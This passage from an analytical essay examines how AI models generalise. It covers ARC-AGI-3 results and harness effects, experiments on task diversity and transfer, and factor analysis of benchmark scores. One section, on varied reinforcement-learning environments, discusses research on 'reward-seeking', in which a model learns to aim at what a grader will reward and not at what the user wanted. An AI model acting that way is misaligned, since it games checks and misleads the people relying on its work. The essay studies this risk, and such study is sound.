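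More reasoning helped a lot with the standard harness and hardly at all with the adapter. This makes sense if a model has to work to reconstruct much of its understanding every turn with the standard harness, but can build on what it has with the adapter. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to none. That is harder to explain, because there should have been little private reasoning to retain. Perhaps Astra did its thinking in its visible replies, or compaction was more important than retained reasoning.

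According to ARC Prize, Astra's key behaviour was to turn each unfamiliar game into a compact symbolic model. It wrote the game's mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the situation and planning moves. For the paint game, such a model might look like this (the example is invented):

```
K1: facing -> next side
K2: picture[facing] = paint
win: picture == target
```

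Opus 4.7 found the first two rules in these three lines but did not connect them to a goal. Once a model has all three lines, it can plan the whole level before acting and use actions only to carry out the plan. If a move has an unexpected result, it can identify which rule to revise. A description this compact is also easy to keep in notes, so it would lose less than a long chain of reasoning when the harness discards everything else.

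Older models could do something similar when a harness required it. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) introduced Schema, a harness that has a model write each game as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. DeepMind's code world models use the same idea, but with Schema the model has to discover the rules by playing. Schema scored 98.98% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol.

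These figures are somewhat inflated. When a game scored below 80, Zeng and colleagues ran it again with a stronger model or setting and kept the better score. Anyone can also study the public games while designing a harness. Still, Sol scored 13.3% on the same games with ARC Prize's harness, so it could do much more than it did unprompted. Astra seems to have adopted the approach without a harness that required it.

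### Was the test the same in September?

Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8% were the most widely shared figures, but they come from different harnesses, as Constantin points out. The closest comparison for Sol's 7.8% is Astra's 62.7%, and even that comparison is valid only if the test stayed the same.

The scoring changed once, before either model's test. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026), on April 14 the human baseline for each level moved from the second-best person to the median one, which made it easier to match. The same update introduced the bonus for beating the baseline and new versions of 15 games. These changes might slightly affect comparisons with the scores from March. Even if the median person took twice as many actions as the second-best, the score for a completed level would only quadruple, so a score of 0.5% would rise to 2%.

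It is less clear whether the standard harness changed. According to the March prompt, the model's entire reply would carry over to the next turn. In July, according to OpenAI, the model could see its notes until the record became too long. In September, ARC Prize wrote that a model could carry its chosen notes "throughout the environment". This may mean that notes now last for a whole game, in which case the harness had become more helpful by the time of Astra's test, or it may be a looser description of the same arrangement. The changelog lists no change to the harness, but it covers the software that runs the games, not the tests of commercial models.

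In any case, most of Astra's lead over Sol came from the model rather than a better harness. OpenAI's two settings nearly tripled Sol's score on the public games. If they had the same effect on the semi-private games, Sol would have reached about 23%, still far below Astra's 62.7%. The standard harness also can't have provided everything those settings do, because the adapter raised Astra's score by a further 37 points.

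Constantin's headline is true of the last part of Astra's score, since the same weights scored 62.7% or 99.9% depending on the software around them. But the adapter contains no information about the games. Astra still has to learn them, and the adapter lets it remember what it has learned.

### The results in December

By December, other developers had caught up. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports these scores from the results that ARC Prize released on December 4:

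| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not reported |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The gap between harnesses is even larger for Gemini 4 Argon than for Astra. The two models score almost the same with the adapter, but are 20 points apart with the standard harness. The standard harness may now mostly measure how well a model copes with losing its reasoning, which is a useful skill but different from the ability to learn a game.

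ARC Prize also runs an open competition on the website Kaggle, in which teams submit complete systems that run without internet access. Tufa Labs won the *ARC-AGI-3* track with 72.56%. The rules let teams design a harness specifically for these games, so this score isn't comparable with those in the table. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* offers $700,000 to the first eligible system that scores 100%, and nobody has claimed it yet.

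The competition shows that these games no longer require the largest commercial models. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry based on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model with 176 billion weights, compressed to run on a single graphics card for nine hours. It scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard, which is separate from the final ranking. The system tests its hypotheses about a game with short series of moves and records confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts in files. It can still read these files when its earlier history no longer fits in its prompt. It did not train any weights on the test games, so whatever it learned about them was in its prompt and files.

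Models sometimes play better with a simpler harness. ARC Prize (2026) awarded its first milestone prize, for a round that closed on June 30, to an earlier system from Tufa Labs, in which a 27-billion-weight Qwen model played by writing and running Python. Tufa Labs found that the model did better when it improvised than when it used hand-made tools, and that the gains came from better base models and from letting the model see the game as an image. The third-placed entrant had written a way to generate several possible moves and choose between them, but its best-scoring run had all this extra machinery turned off. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the designers did most of the thinking.

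### Have the models practised on similar games?

Astra learned most levels of the semi-private games in fewer actions than the median person who completed them. This seems to be strong evidence of general capability, because the games are not public and people designed them to be unlike existing games. Recall can't explain the result if the model has never seen the game. But a developer could have trained its models on many similar games, and a model might have seen some of the test games.

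Leakage is possible but probably can't explain much. ARC Prize requires developers not to retain any data from its tests, but acknowledges in its testing policy that some semi-private games may leak over time. The fully private games don't have this problem, because competition entries run offline. Tufa Labs' winning score suggests that a system can do well on games that no developer could have collected.

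In April, ARC Prize wrote that the private games were much harder than the public ones, but by November the policy described the public games as the harder set. Sol's scores of 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones fit the April description. According to the policy, a narrowing gap between public and semi-private scores can be a sign that the semi-private games have leaked. By that logic, a reversal deserves investigation, although ARC Prize may have revised its view of the difficulty after testing more systems.

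Training on similar games is harder to rule out. ARC Prize believes that developers trained on puzzles like those in its two earlier benchmarks, deliberately or not, and there is other evidence that such targeted training works. The winning score on ARC-AGI-2, the second benchmark, rose from 24% to 91% in a year. Faisal also reports that a network with only 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on that competition's public leaderboard. Broad knowledge of the world can't explain the score of a network that small.

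The same approach would be practical for *ARC-AGI-3*. Its public software runs games at over 2,000 frames per second, so a program could make a million moves in less than ten minutes if each took one frame. A developer could have a model invent thousands of games in this format and reward it for winning quickly. ARC Prize says it tries to discount gains from such training on its official leaderboard, but it can't inspect how a commercial model was made. OpenAI has not published Astra's training data, so there is no public evidence on whether Astra was trained this way.

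There is one documented case of training on related play, though on a much smaller scale. After six hours, one of Frieder's entries switched to weights trained with reinforcement learning, and his system records its own play for this kind of training. He concludes that the high scores came from many complementary choices, not from any single component.

Suppose Astra did practise on thousands of similar games. It would have learned to try each key once, to treat the first level as a lesson and to expect later levels to combine earlier ideas. It might also have learned to write down rules in shorthand. But it would still have to discover what the keys do in a new game by playing it. Practice on this scale would make Astra's skill less impressive by Chollet's measure, which counts experience against a system, but Astra would still be able to learn new games of this kind.

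We don't yet know how different a game can be before that ability fails. All 135 games use the same grid and the same few controls, and they wait for the player to move. A game with hidden cards, thousands of possible actions or a clock would be a harder test. OpenAI notes that Sol beat a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game released after Sol's training cutoff. But that game has a stated goal and readable cards, and it is a sequel to a popular game that Sol's training data probably covered at length.

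The human comparison is also limited because it counts only actions, not cost. Astra needed less experience of each game than most people did, but running it cost far more than paying them. Its best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game. ARC Prize paid its testers $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved, which comes to between $13 and $21 per game.

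## How many tasks must a model train on before it can handle new ones of the same kind?

Outsiders don't know how many practice games GPT-6 Astra played before it was tested on the private games of *ARC-AGI-3*, so they can learn little from its success about how much practice such a skill takes. Experiments with small models, trained from scratch on invented tasks, are more informative.

### Two ways to guess a hidden rule

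Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained models on linear regression, the problem of fitting a straight-line relationship to data. Each task is a hidden vector w, which is a list of eight numbers. The prompt contains up to 16 examples, each with an input x, also a list of eight numbers, and an output y:

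$$y = w \cdot x + \text{noise}$$

The dot means multiplying each number in x by the matching number in w and adding the results. To predict y for the next x, the model has to infer something about w from the examples, which is a simple case of in-context learning.

The researchers drew M vectors at random from a bell curve and built every training prompt from one of them, with fresh inputs and noise each time. They tested the model on new vectors from the same bell curve. The best possible predictions are known for regression, so they could compare the model with two ideal predictors.

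The *seen-tasks predictor* assumes that w is one of the M training vectors. It checks how well each of them fits the examples in the prompt, and takes an average that gives far more weight to those that fit well:

$$\hat{w}_{\text{seen}} = \frac{\sum_i e^{-E_i / 2\sigma^2}\, w_i}{\sum_i e^{-E_i / 2\sigma^2}}$$

Here E_i is the total squared error of vector i on the examples, and σ² is the variance of the noise. This predictor has the lowest possible error on the training tasks.

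*Ridge regression* allows any w. It assumes only that w comes from the bell curve, so that values near zero are more likely than large ones:

$$\hat{w}_{\text{ridge}} = (X^{\top}X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^{\top} y$$

X contains all the inputs in the prompt, y contains all the outputs, and I is the identity matrix. If w is a single number, the formula reduces to Σxᵢyᵢ / (Σxᵢ² + σ²).

In that one-dimensional case, suppose the bell curve has variance 1 and the noise has variance 0.25. The model trained on the tasks w = 1 and w = -1, and the new task is w = 3. The prompt contains one example, x = 1 and y = 3, and the model must predict y when x is 1 again.

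| Training task | Its prediction for the example | Squared error | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 1 | 1 | 4 | e⁻⁸ |
| w = -1 | -1 | 16 | e⁻³² |

The weight on w = 1 is about 26 billion times the weight on w = -1, so the seen-tasks predictor outputs almost exactly 1. Ridge regression gives 3 / (1 + 0.25) = 2.4, which is below 3 because it treats part of such a large value as noise. With 16 copies of the same example, ridge regression would give 2.95, but the seen-tasks predictor would still output 1 because no number of examples can move it to a task it has ruled out.

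The seen-tasks predictor is better on tasks from training, though. If w is 1 but noise makes the example y = 1.5, it still predicts 1, while ridge regression predicts 1.2.

### The switch at about 16,000 to 33,000 tasks

With up to about 64 training tasks, the models behaved like the seen-tasks predictor, doing very well on those tasks and badly on new ones. As the number of training tasks grew, the models behaved more like ridge regression, and with 32,768 tasks they matched it on new ones.

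Because this change was gradual, Raventós and colleagues located the switch by training longer on the same set of tasks. With up to 16,384 (2¹⁴) tasks, extra training pushed the model towards the seen-tasks predictor, as we would expect, since that is the way to reduce its training error. With 32,768 (2¹⁵) tasks, extra training pushed the model towards ridge regression instead.

By the end of the standard training run, a model trained on 32,768 tasks had seen each of them about 3,900 times. It could have reduced its error by learning them individually, but it learned a method that works for any vector. The researchers tested whether this was because the model couldn't tell so many vectors apart and blurred them together. They added the best possible amount of blur to the seen-tasks predictor, and the models still did better than this predictor on new tasks.

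The model could handle new tasks even though its training tasks covered little of the space of possible tasks. When the researchers lengthened the vectors from 8 numbers to 16 and then 32, the threshold rose only from roughly 2¹⁴ training tasks to 2¹⁵ and then 2¹⁶ (65,536). A grid with two values for each of 32 numbers would have over four billion points, so 65,536 tasks leave nearly all of the space empty. The seen-tasks predictor, which needs to have seen a task similar to the new one, did worse as the vectors grew longer. A model trained on about a million tasks stayed close to ridge regression at all three lengths.

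A smaller model had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, perhaps because it had less room to memorise. Penalising large weights during training also lowered the threshold, but made the predictions less accurate.

### A billion functions of two kinds

All the new tasks in that experiment were linear functions, like the training tasks. In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) tested what happens when the kind of function changes. They trained models with 9.5 million weights on a restricted number of kinds of function, but drew a new function for each of about a billion prompts, so the number of tasks was practically unlimited.

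One model trained on a mixture of straight lines and waves predicted a line or a wave depending on which its examples came from. In a similar test with two kinds of linear function, a model trained on both was about as accurate on each as a model trained only on that kind, even though it had to recognise the kind from the examples.

The researchers then added a line and a wave together, which produces a slope with ripples. The model had trained on hundreds of millions of lines and as many waves, but never on a sum of the two. It did reasonably well when one part dominated, because the result was then close to a line or wave alone. When both parts mattered, its predictions were erratic and didn't fit even the examples in the prompt.

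The model also failed on waves with very high or very low frequencies, which hardly ever appeared in training, though it handled moderately rare ones. The training waves averaged one cycle per unit of x, and only about 100 in a billion had a frequency below 0.01 or above 5.

*Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation that fits both sets of results. In its experiments, a model given an unfamiliar kind of function behaved as if it chose a kind it knew from pretraining and adjusted it to fit the examples. On this account, the regression models learned the whole class of linear functions from a sample of its members, so they could fit a vector they had never seen. The model trained on lines and waves learned those two classes, neither of which includes a rippling slope.

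### How widely the training tasks spread

Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, kept the functions linear but took the training vectors from only part of the range. Each vector has ten numbers and a length of 1, so it is a point on a sphere in ten dimensions. The training vectors all lie within a certain angle of one fixed direction, like the points within a certain distance of the North Pole. An angle of 90° covers half the sphere, and 180° covers all of it.

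When the angle of the training region was less than about 120°, models did well on new vectors inside the region and worse on vectors outside it. From about 120°, they did equally well everywhere, including at points almost opposite the centre of the region. With noisy outputs, this change came at about 135°. The ideal predictor for the training data would have failed outside the region at any angle below 180°, because it assigns zero probability to vectors there. As in the earlier experiment, the models learned something more general than their training rewarded.

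Generalising from the region within 120° to the rest of the sphere is a smaller step than it sounds, because in ten dimensions that region covers about 94% of the sphere, and the region within 135° covers over 99%. But the threshold was also near 120° in three dimensions, where the region covers only 75%. Some success outside the training region also appeared from 45°, which in ten dimensions is less than 1% of the sphere. Training on a narrow range of tasks therefore helped somewhat with distant ones, but full performance on them required training on most of the range.

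Goddard and colleagues also varied both the number of vectors and their spread across 480 models. Models trained on few vectors memorised them. Models trained on many vectors from a small region handled new ones from that region but not from elsewhere. Only models trained on many widely spread vectors handled the whole sphere.

Narrow training also had an advantage when the prompt contained only a few examples. Models trained on a small region beat a general-purpose statistical method on vectors from that region. Their training had already narrowed the range of likely answers, so they needed less evidence. Similarly, a model trained on a lot of Python can infer what a half-finished Python program is for.

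Training on varied tasks therefore lets a model handle new tasks within the range it has seen. It can also let the model handle tasks beyond that range if the training tasks already span much of the family and the new ones follow the same kind of rule, but even then there are exceptions. Goddard and colleagues cite another experiment in which models failed on vectors at right angles to all those in training. They suggest the models failed because such vectors have nothing in common with the training tasks by the natural measure of similarity.

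### From vectors to languages

Nobody knows how to measure the angle between two programming languages, so it is hard to say whether MoonBit is a new point inside the region of familiar languages and Unlambda a point outside it. Transfer scores between human languages are perhaps the closest thing to such a measure, but they change with the size of the model and the length of training.

Counting tasks is just as hard. Translation from French could count as one task, or as a separate task for each subject and style. Raventós and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to divide a huge collection of text into tasks, so we can't look up a language model's equivalent of their threshold of about 16,000 to 33,000 tasks. Their threshold also varied with model size and vector length, so it wouldn't be a constant even if we could count tasks.

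Yadlowsky and colleagues tried to narrow the gap by turning their numbers into tokens, so that a model could train on them the way a language model trains on text. The model barely learned, and they left the question open.

The failures in these experiments may also be less relevant to current models than the successes. A small regression model has to answer in a single step, whereas a reasoning model given examples that follow a slope with ripples can plot them and use a few lines of Python to test whether a line plus a wave fits. It can do this because its training covered curve fitting, so it is still unclear whether it could handle a problem that none of its methods suits.

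The successes show that ordinary training on a prediction task can produce a method that works on tasks the model has never seen, even when memorising would have given a lower training error. This refutes the argument that a model trained to predict its data can only recombine what it has stored, but it doesn't show which abilities of a large model came about this way.

### Instruction tuning on many tasks

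The experiments suggest that adding new kinds of task should help more than adding more examples of the same ones. Researchers tested this on larger models in 2021 and 2022 with *instruction tuning*, which is fine-tuning on many tasks, each phrased as an instruction.

In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), Wei, Bosma and colleagues fine-tuned a Google model with 137 billion weights on over 60 datasets, sorted into 12 groups such as translation and sentiment analysis. To test the fine-tuned model, FLAN, on one group, they left that whole group out of the fine-tuning. Without demonstrations in the prompt, FLAN did better than GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. Its average score on held-out groups generally rose as they trained on more groups, with no sign of levelling off at seven groups.

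Instruction tuning made models with eight billion weights or fewer worse at held-out tasks. The researchers suggested that learning the training tasks used up these models' capacity. In the regression experiments, by contrast, a smaller model needed fewer tasks before it switched to the general method.

*Super-NaturalInstructions*, by Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022), has many more tasks, 1,616 in all, with written instructions for each. In its main English experiments, models were trained on up to 757 tasks and tested on 119 others from categories that were not in the training. Each doubling of the number of training tasks raised scores by about the same amount. Adding more examples of each task stopped helping at around 64 per task. A model with 770 million weights trained on 757 tasks scored about as well as one with three billion weights trained on 128 tasks.

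So variety helped more than repetition, as in the regression experiments. But performance improved steadily, with no threshold after which a model could handle any task. Each further gain of the same size requires doubling the number of tasks, which soon becomes expensive when people have to write them.

The held-out tasks were also new only relative to the fine-tuning data, since pretraining text is full of summaries, translations, and questions with answers. Instruction tuning may mainly have taught the models to recognise what an instruction was asking for and to do something they could already do. General post-training probably had a similar effect in Gleam, by helping models use what they had already learned from text.

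### Reinforcement learning on an unfamiliar puzzle

To test whether training can add a skill a model lacked, researchers need tasks that the model reliably fails beforehand. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, adapted such a task from *Manufactoria*, a browser game from 2010. Robots arrive carrying strips of coloured tape, and the player builds a factory that accepts or rejects each robot based on its tape. The factory can only remove a colour from the front of the tape, sending the robot down a different path for each colour, or add a colour to the end. The researchers invented a text notation for these factories, so no model could have seen solutions written in it.

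In one family of puzzles, the factory must accept tapes containing a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. The small model Qwen3-4B solved none of the 100 test puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning on 742 other puzzles from the family, it solved all 100.

The training had two stages. Rewarding only complete solutions didn't work at first because the model never produced one. The researchers therefore began by rewarding it for the share of test tapes that its factory handled correctly. This raised the rate of complete solutions only slightly, but gave the model occasional successes to learn from. They then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 training steps, then suddenly rose to nearly 100%.

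This is evidence against the common claim that reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable at what it can already do occasionally. The model may still have learned the component skills in pretraining, since recognising a pattern in a sequence is a standard topic in computer science. *Select and Improve* (2026) found in a controlled experiment that reinforcement learning can teach a model to match different problems with different strategies from its pretraining data. If that holds more widely, the variety in pretraining determines which strategies reinforcement learning can draw on.

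Training on other puzzles could replace the partial rewards, but this depended on which puzzles were used. Sun and colleagues first trained the model on easy *Manufactoria* puzzles and then on one of two intermediate families of similar difficulty. The model went on to master the target family after training on puzzles that required the factory to match more general colour patterns. It made little progress on the target after training on puzzles that required the factory to read the colours as binary digits and accept numbers above a certain size. An additional family therefore helps if its solutions resemble those of the new one, and training on more families does not guarantee that resemblance.

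### Harder, combined and different problems

Sun and colleagues used another kind of problem to measure how far a trained skill extends. The model had to write a program that simulates balls bouncing inside moving or rotating containers. They trained Qwen3-4B on 1,000 basic problems from each of six families, with features such as gravity, a rotating container or several balls. Before training, the model had solved almost none of the harder or combined versions.

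| Test problems | Solved after training |
|---|---|
| Basic, as in training | 70% to 85% |
| Easy, one step harder than training | 50% to 75% |
| Medium | 15% to 50% |
| Hard | below 10% |
| Two features combined, such as gravity and a moving container | 60% to 70% |
| A different kind of motion, such as a ball that repeats the same path forever | near zero |

The success with combinations is surprising, given that the small models failed to add a line to a wave. Sun and colleagues think the difference is due to code. A program can contain one routine for gravity and another for the moving container, and combining them mostly means putting both in the same file. The small models had to produce a single number and had no such parts to combine. This could also help explain why coding agents adapt so well to strange tasks, since they can build solutions from pieces they already know how to write.

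The near-zero score for different kinds of motion is harder to interpret. The researchers attribute it to the need for a new way of solving the problem, whereas the combinations only required existing methods. They trained on a fixed set of six families, so the experiment doesn't show whether sixty would have closed the gap. The model was also small and dates from 2025, when bouncing balls were already a popular informal test of language models, so it may have partly learned the skill before the experiment began.

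### What very varied training selects for

Developers now train on far more than six families. Lambert (2026) writes in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* that by December 2026, reinforcement learning for agents covered about a million environments, which are tasks with their own tools and ways of checking success. He estimates that this stage now generally uses more computing power than pretraining. Epoch AI cites a September 2025 news report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year.

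Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, provides a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make some traits more common. Variety in the training environments may be one of those pressures, since it favours strategies that work across them.

Training on more environments gives strategies that work everywhere a growing advantage over tricks that work in only one environment, provided that a reward in one environment also makes the model more likely to use the strategy in others. Suppose a model makes a million attempts in training, split evenly across the environments. A trick that works in only one environment has 10,000 attempts in which to earn rewards and become more common if there are 100 environments, but only ten if there are 100,000. A strategy that works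 everywhere can earn rewards in all million attempts in both cases.

One strategy that works across environments is to experiment, write down the rules and test them, as Astra did in its games. If varied training produced that habit, it gave the model an ability to learn that might extend well beyond the training environments. But other strategies also work across environments, such as trying to work out what the grader will reward and aiming for that, which researchers call *reward-seeking*.

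*Physics of RL* hypothesises that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, and explores this in a simplified mathematical model. In this model, even if reward-seeking reasoning is very rare at the start, enough variety in training lets it prevail over behaviour that earns rewards without reasoning about them. The relationship is close to a power law, so each tenfold drop in the initial frequency of reward-seeking multiplies the variety required by a roughly constant factor. This is also a toy model, and its thresholds are no easier to translate into numbers of real environments than those from regression.

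The two strategies could produce the same scores on new tasks that resemble the training environments, since both involve finding out what counts as success. They would lead to different behaviour on a task with no grader, or with one that checks the wrong thing. A model that had learned to investigate its surroundings might still do what the user wanted, while a reward-seeking model might try to guess how somebody would mark the result.

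## Does ability in one family of tasks carry over to another?

Most of the transfer described so far has been between closely related languages or tasks, such as French and Spanish or two sets of *Manufactoria* puzzles. If a single ability explained the whole range of what a model can do, practice in one family should also help in seemingly unrelated ones. For example, training on card games should improve algebra. Developers have to train each ability if the model instead relies on many separate ones.

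### From card games to algebra

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on three small games and tested them on mathematics and science. The games were tic-tac-toe, a simple negotiation, and Kuhn poker, which uses only three cards. One model played both sides, so its opponent improved as it did. The reward came at the end of each game and was 1 for a win, -1 for a loss and 0 for a draw.

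The two sides of a game are often unequal, so the training compares each result with what that side usually gets:

$$A = R - b$$

Training subtracts the running average for the same role in the same game from each result, and the difference determines how strongly the model's moves are reinforced. If the player who starts at tic-tac-toe averages 0.4, a win counts as 0.6 instead of 1, and a loss as -1.4 instead of -1. Without this correction the models stopped reasoning, and the text they wrote before each move shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing.

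The table gives average scores on eight benchmarks, six of them in mathematics. For comparison, the researchers also fine-tuned each model on 25,000 games played by a stronger model:

| Model | Before | After copying expert games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B, base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
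| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The three base models gained 8 to 10.5 points, though this training included no mathematics problems. Playing only poker gave Qwen3-4B most of the gain from all three games, bringing it to 43.4. But the two models that had already been post-trained gained 2.0 and 1.4 points.

This pattern fits the common objection that such training only brings out abilities the base model already had. A three-card game can't teach a model algebra, but it could get a base model to reason carefully before answering, and so to use the algebra it learned in pretraining. A model that has already learned to reason has less to gain from this training.

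The results on other games support the objection. The base model won 0.2% of its games against Gemini 2.0 Flash at Pig Dice, a game not used in training. After training on tic-tac-toe alone, it won 97.6%, the same as the ordinary instruct model. Tic-tac-toe involves no dice, so the training probably fixed a basic problem, such as failing to state a legal move in the right format. The base model also did worse than random play at tic-tac-toe. Across six games, the instruct model averaged 57.6% and the model trained on all three games averaged 59.5%.

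Self-play helped more than training against a fixed opponent, and training against an opponent that moved at random made the models collapse.

Liu and colleagues think the games teach patterns of reasoning. In poker, for example, a player with the worst card can work out that calling a bet loses two chips and folding loses one. GPT-4.1 found expected-value calculations like this in 78% of games late in training and in 28% of mathematics solutions. It found case-by-case reasoning in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions. These figures show that the same habits appear in both games and mathematics, but not that the habits produced the right answers. In the paper's example of an expected-value calculation in mathematics, the model wrongly treats numbers from one shuffled list as independent.

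### Rewards and worked solutions

Whether a skill carries over also depends on how the model learned it. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 mathematics problems in two ways. One copy learned from worked solutions by a larger model, keeping only those with correct answers. The other learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for the right final answer. These are the average scores, calculated from the individual tests:

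| Tests | Base model | Worked solutions | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Science, medicine and coding | 36.6 | 37.5 | 46.2 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Conversation, common sense, instructions and false statements | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

Both copies of the model became much better at mathematics, but only the one trained with reinforcement learning improved much at science, medicine and coding. Training on worked solutions lowered the model's score for following instructions from 69.2 to 42.3, whereas the copy trained with reinforcement learning scored 70.0. Šnajdr and colleagues saw a similar contrast when they tested translation on new languages.

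Both methods raised the planning scores more than fivefold, so the base model was probably failing to answer in the expected form. The planning test also distorts the paper's measure of transfer, which divides the average relative gain outside mathematics by the average relative gain within it. A third copy, trained on shorter worked solutions without extended reasoning, scored 741 on this measure for other reasoning tasks, compared with 80 for reinforcement learning. Its score was high because it had barely improved at mathematics, and most of its gain elsewhere came from planning.

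Huan and colleagues also checked over 20 existing open models and found that those trained by reinforcement learning generally transferred better. The models also differ in size and training data, so the controlled experiment is better evidence.

The difference probably arises because reinforcement learning makes the model's own successful attempts more likely, while training on worked solutions pulls the model towards text it didn't write. When the researchers asked for a resignation email, only 14 tokens in the reinforcement-trained model's reply had a different rank from the one the base model gave them. In the reply from the model trained on worked solutions, 158 did, many of them words like "Wait" and "Hmm" that belong in a mathematics solution.

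The same finding supports the objection. If reinforcement learning changes so few words, the base model could already produce most of each answer, although a few words can change the direction of an argument. Reinforcement learning did give a model a new skill in *Manufactoria*, but the training puzzles came from the same game. Neither *SPIRAL* nor the mathematics experiment shows that training on one family of tasks gave a model a skill in another that the base model lacked.

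### One factor behind many benchmarks

Another way to look for a general ability is to compare many models on many benchmarks. If the models that are best at mathematics are also best at coding, vision and everything else, one underlying ability may explain all of these results. Psychologists have long made this argument about people, because those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others.

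*Principal component analysis* measures how far this is true. It finds the weighted sum of the scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible, then a second sum, unrelated to the first, that accounts for as much as possible of what is left, and so on. Here is an invented example with four models and two benchmarks:

| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Average | Coding minus mathematics |
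|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 40 | 30 | +20 |
| B | 40 | 20 | 30 | -20 |
| C | 60 | 80 | 70 | +20 |
| D | 80 | 60 | 70 | -20 |

The first component is proportional to the average of the two scores and accounts for 80% of the variation, so someone who knew only the averages could predict most of the table. The second is the difference between the two scores and accounts for the remaining 20%.

Models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found strong positive correlations across 14 benchmarks and 39 models from 2019 to 2025. The research group Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks of the same kind, such as two in mathematics, and 0.68 between benchmarks of different kinds. A coding benchmark therefore predicts the ranking of models in mathematics almost as well as another mathematics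 benchmark does.

Epoch AI uses this agreement to put models on a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In outline, it assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C - D)}}$$

C is the model's general capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates all these numbers together from the available results, and sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026.

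There are also separate indices for mathematics and software. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that Astra scored 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software. Claude Fable 5.1 scored two points lower than Astra overall but three points higher in software. These differences are small compared with the 20-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

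In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, an analysis from around the release of Gemini 3 in late 2025, the first component accounted for about half the variation and had positive weights on every benchmark listed. The second component, which was of borderline statistical significance, had high weights on agent tasks, such as operating a computer, and negative weights on vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on this second component were all versions of Claude, hence the title, and the lowest was GPT-5.

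Many models had no score on some tests, so Epoch AI estimated the missing scores from those of similar models. This may have made the scores look more orderly than they are.

### Why a common factor doesn't settle the matter

Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce similar scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so raising it improves them all. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers improve each one because customers want them all.

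The pattern in the invented table could appear even if ability in one family of tasks did not carry over to another. Suppose that models C and D are a year newer than A and B, and that their developers collected far more training data in both mathematics and coding during that year. The average score would then account for most of the variation even if learning mathematics did nothing for coding. Larger training budgets pay for data that covers more tasks, as well as for more computation.

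For the same reason, the correlations are partly an effect of time. Epoch AI notes that one set of results runs from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models released that many years apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Comparing models from the same period is more informative, and these can still differ greatly. Kimi and GPT-5.4 performed equally well on competition problems but very differently in esoteric languages.

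The second component is some evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on coding agents, and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI calls this weak evidence and thinks the money developers spend on specialised training environments may be stronger evidence. That spending is ambiguous too, because developers would also buy varied environments if they expected the training to generalise.

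In the deep world, a rise in general capability should also improve performance on tasks that nobody has trained for, whereas in the contingent world that performance should improve only when a developer pays for it. Epoch AI therefore suggests finding an uncontaminated benchmark of something unusual and checking whether scores on it follow the general index. As with rare programming languages, though, outsiders can only estimate what is unusual for a commercial model.

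### A board game off the trend line

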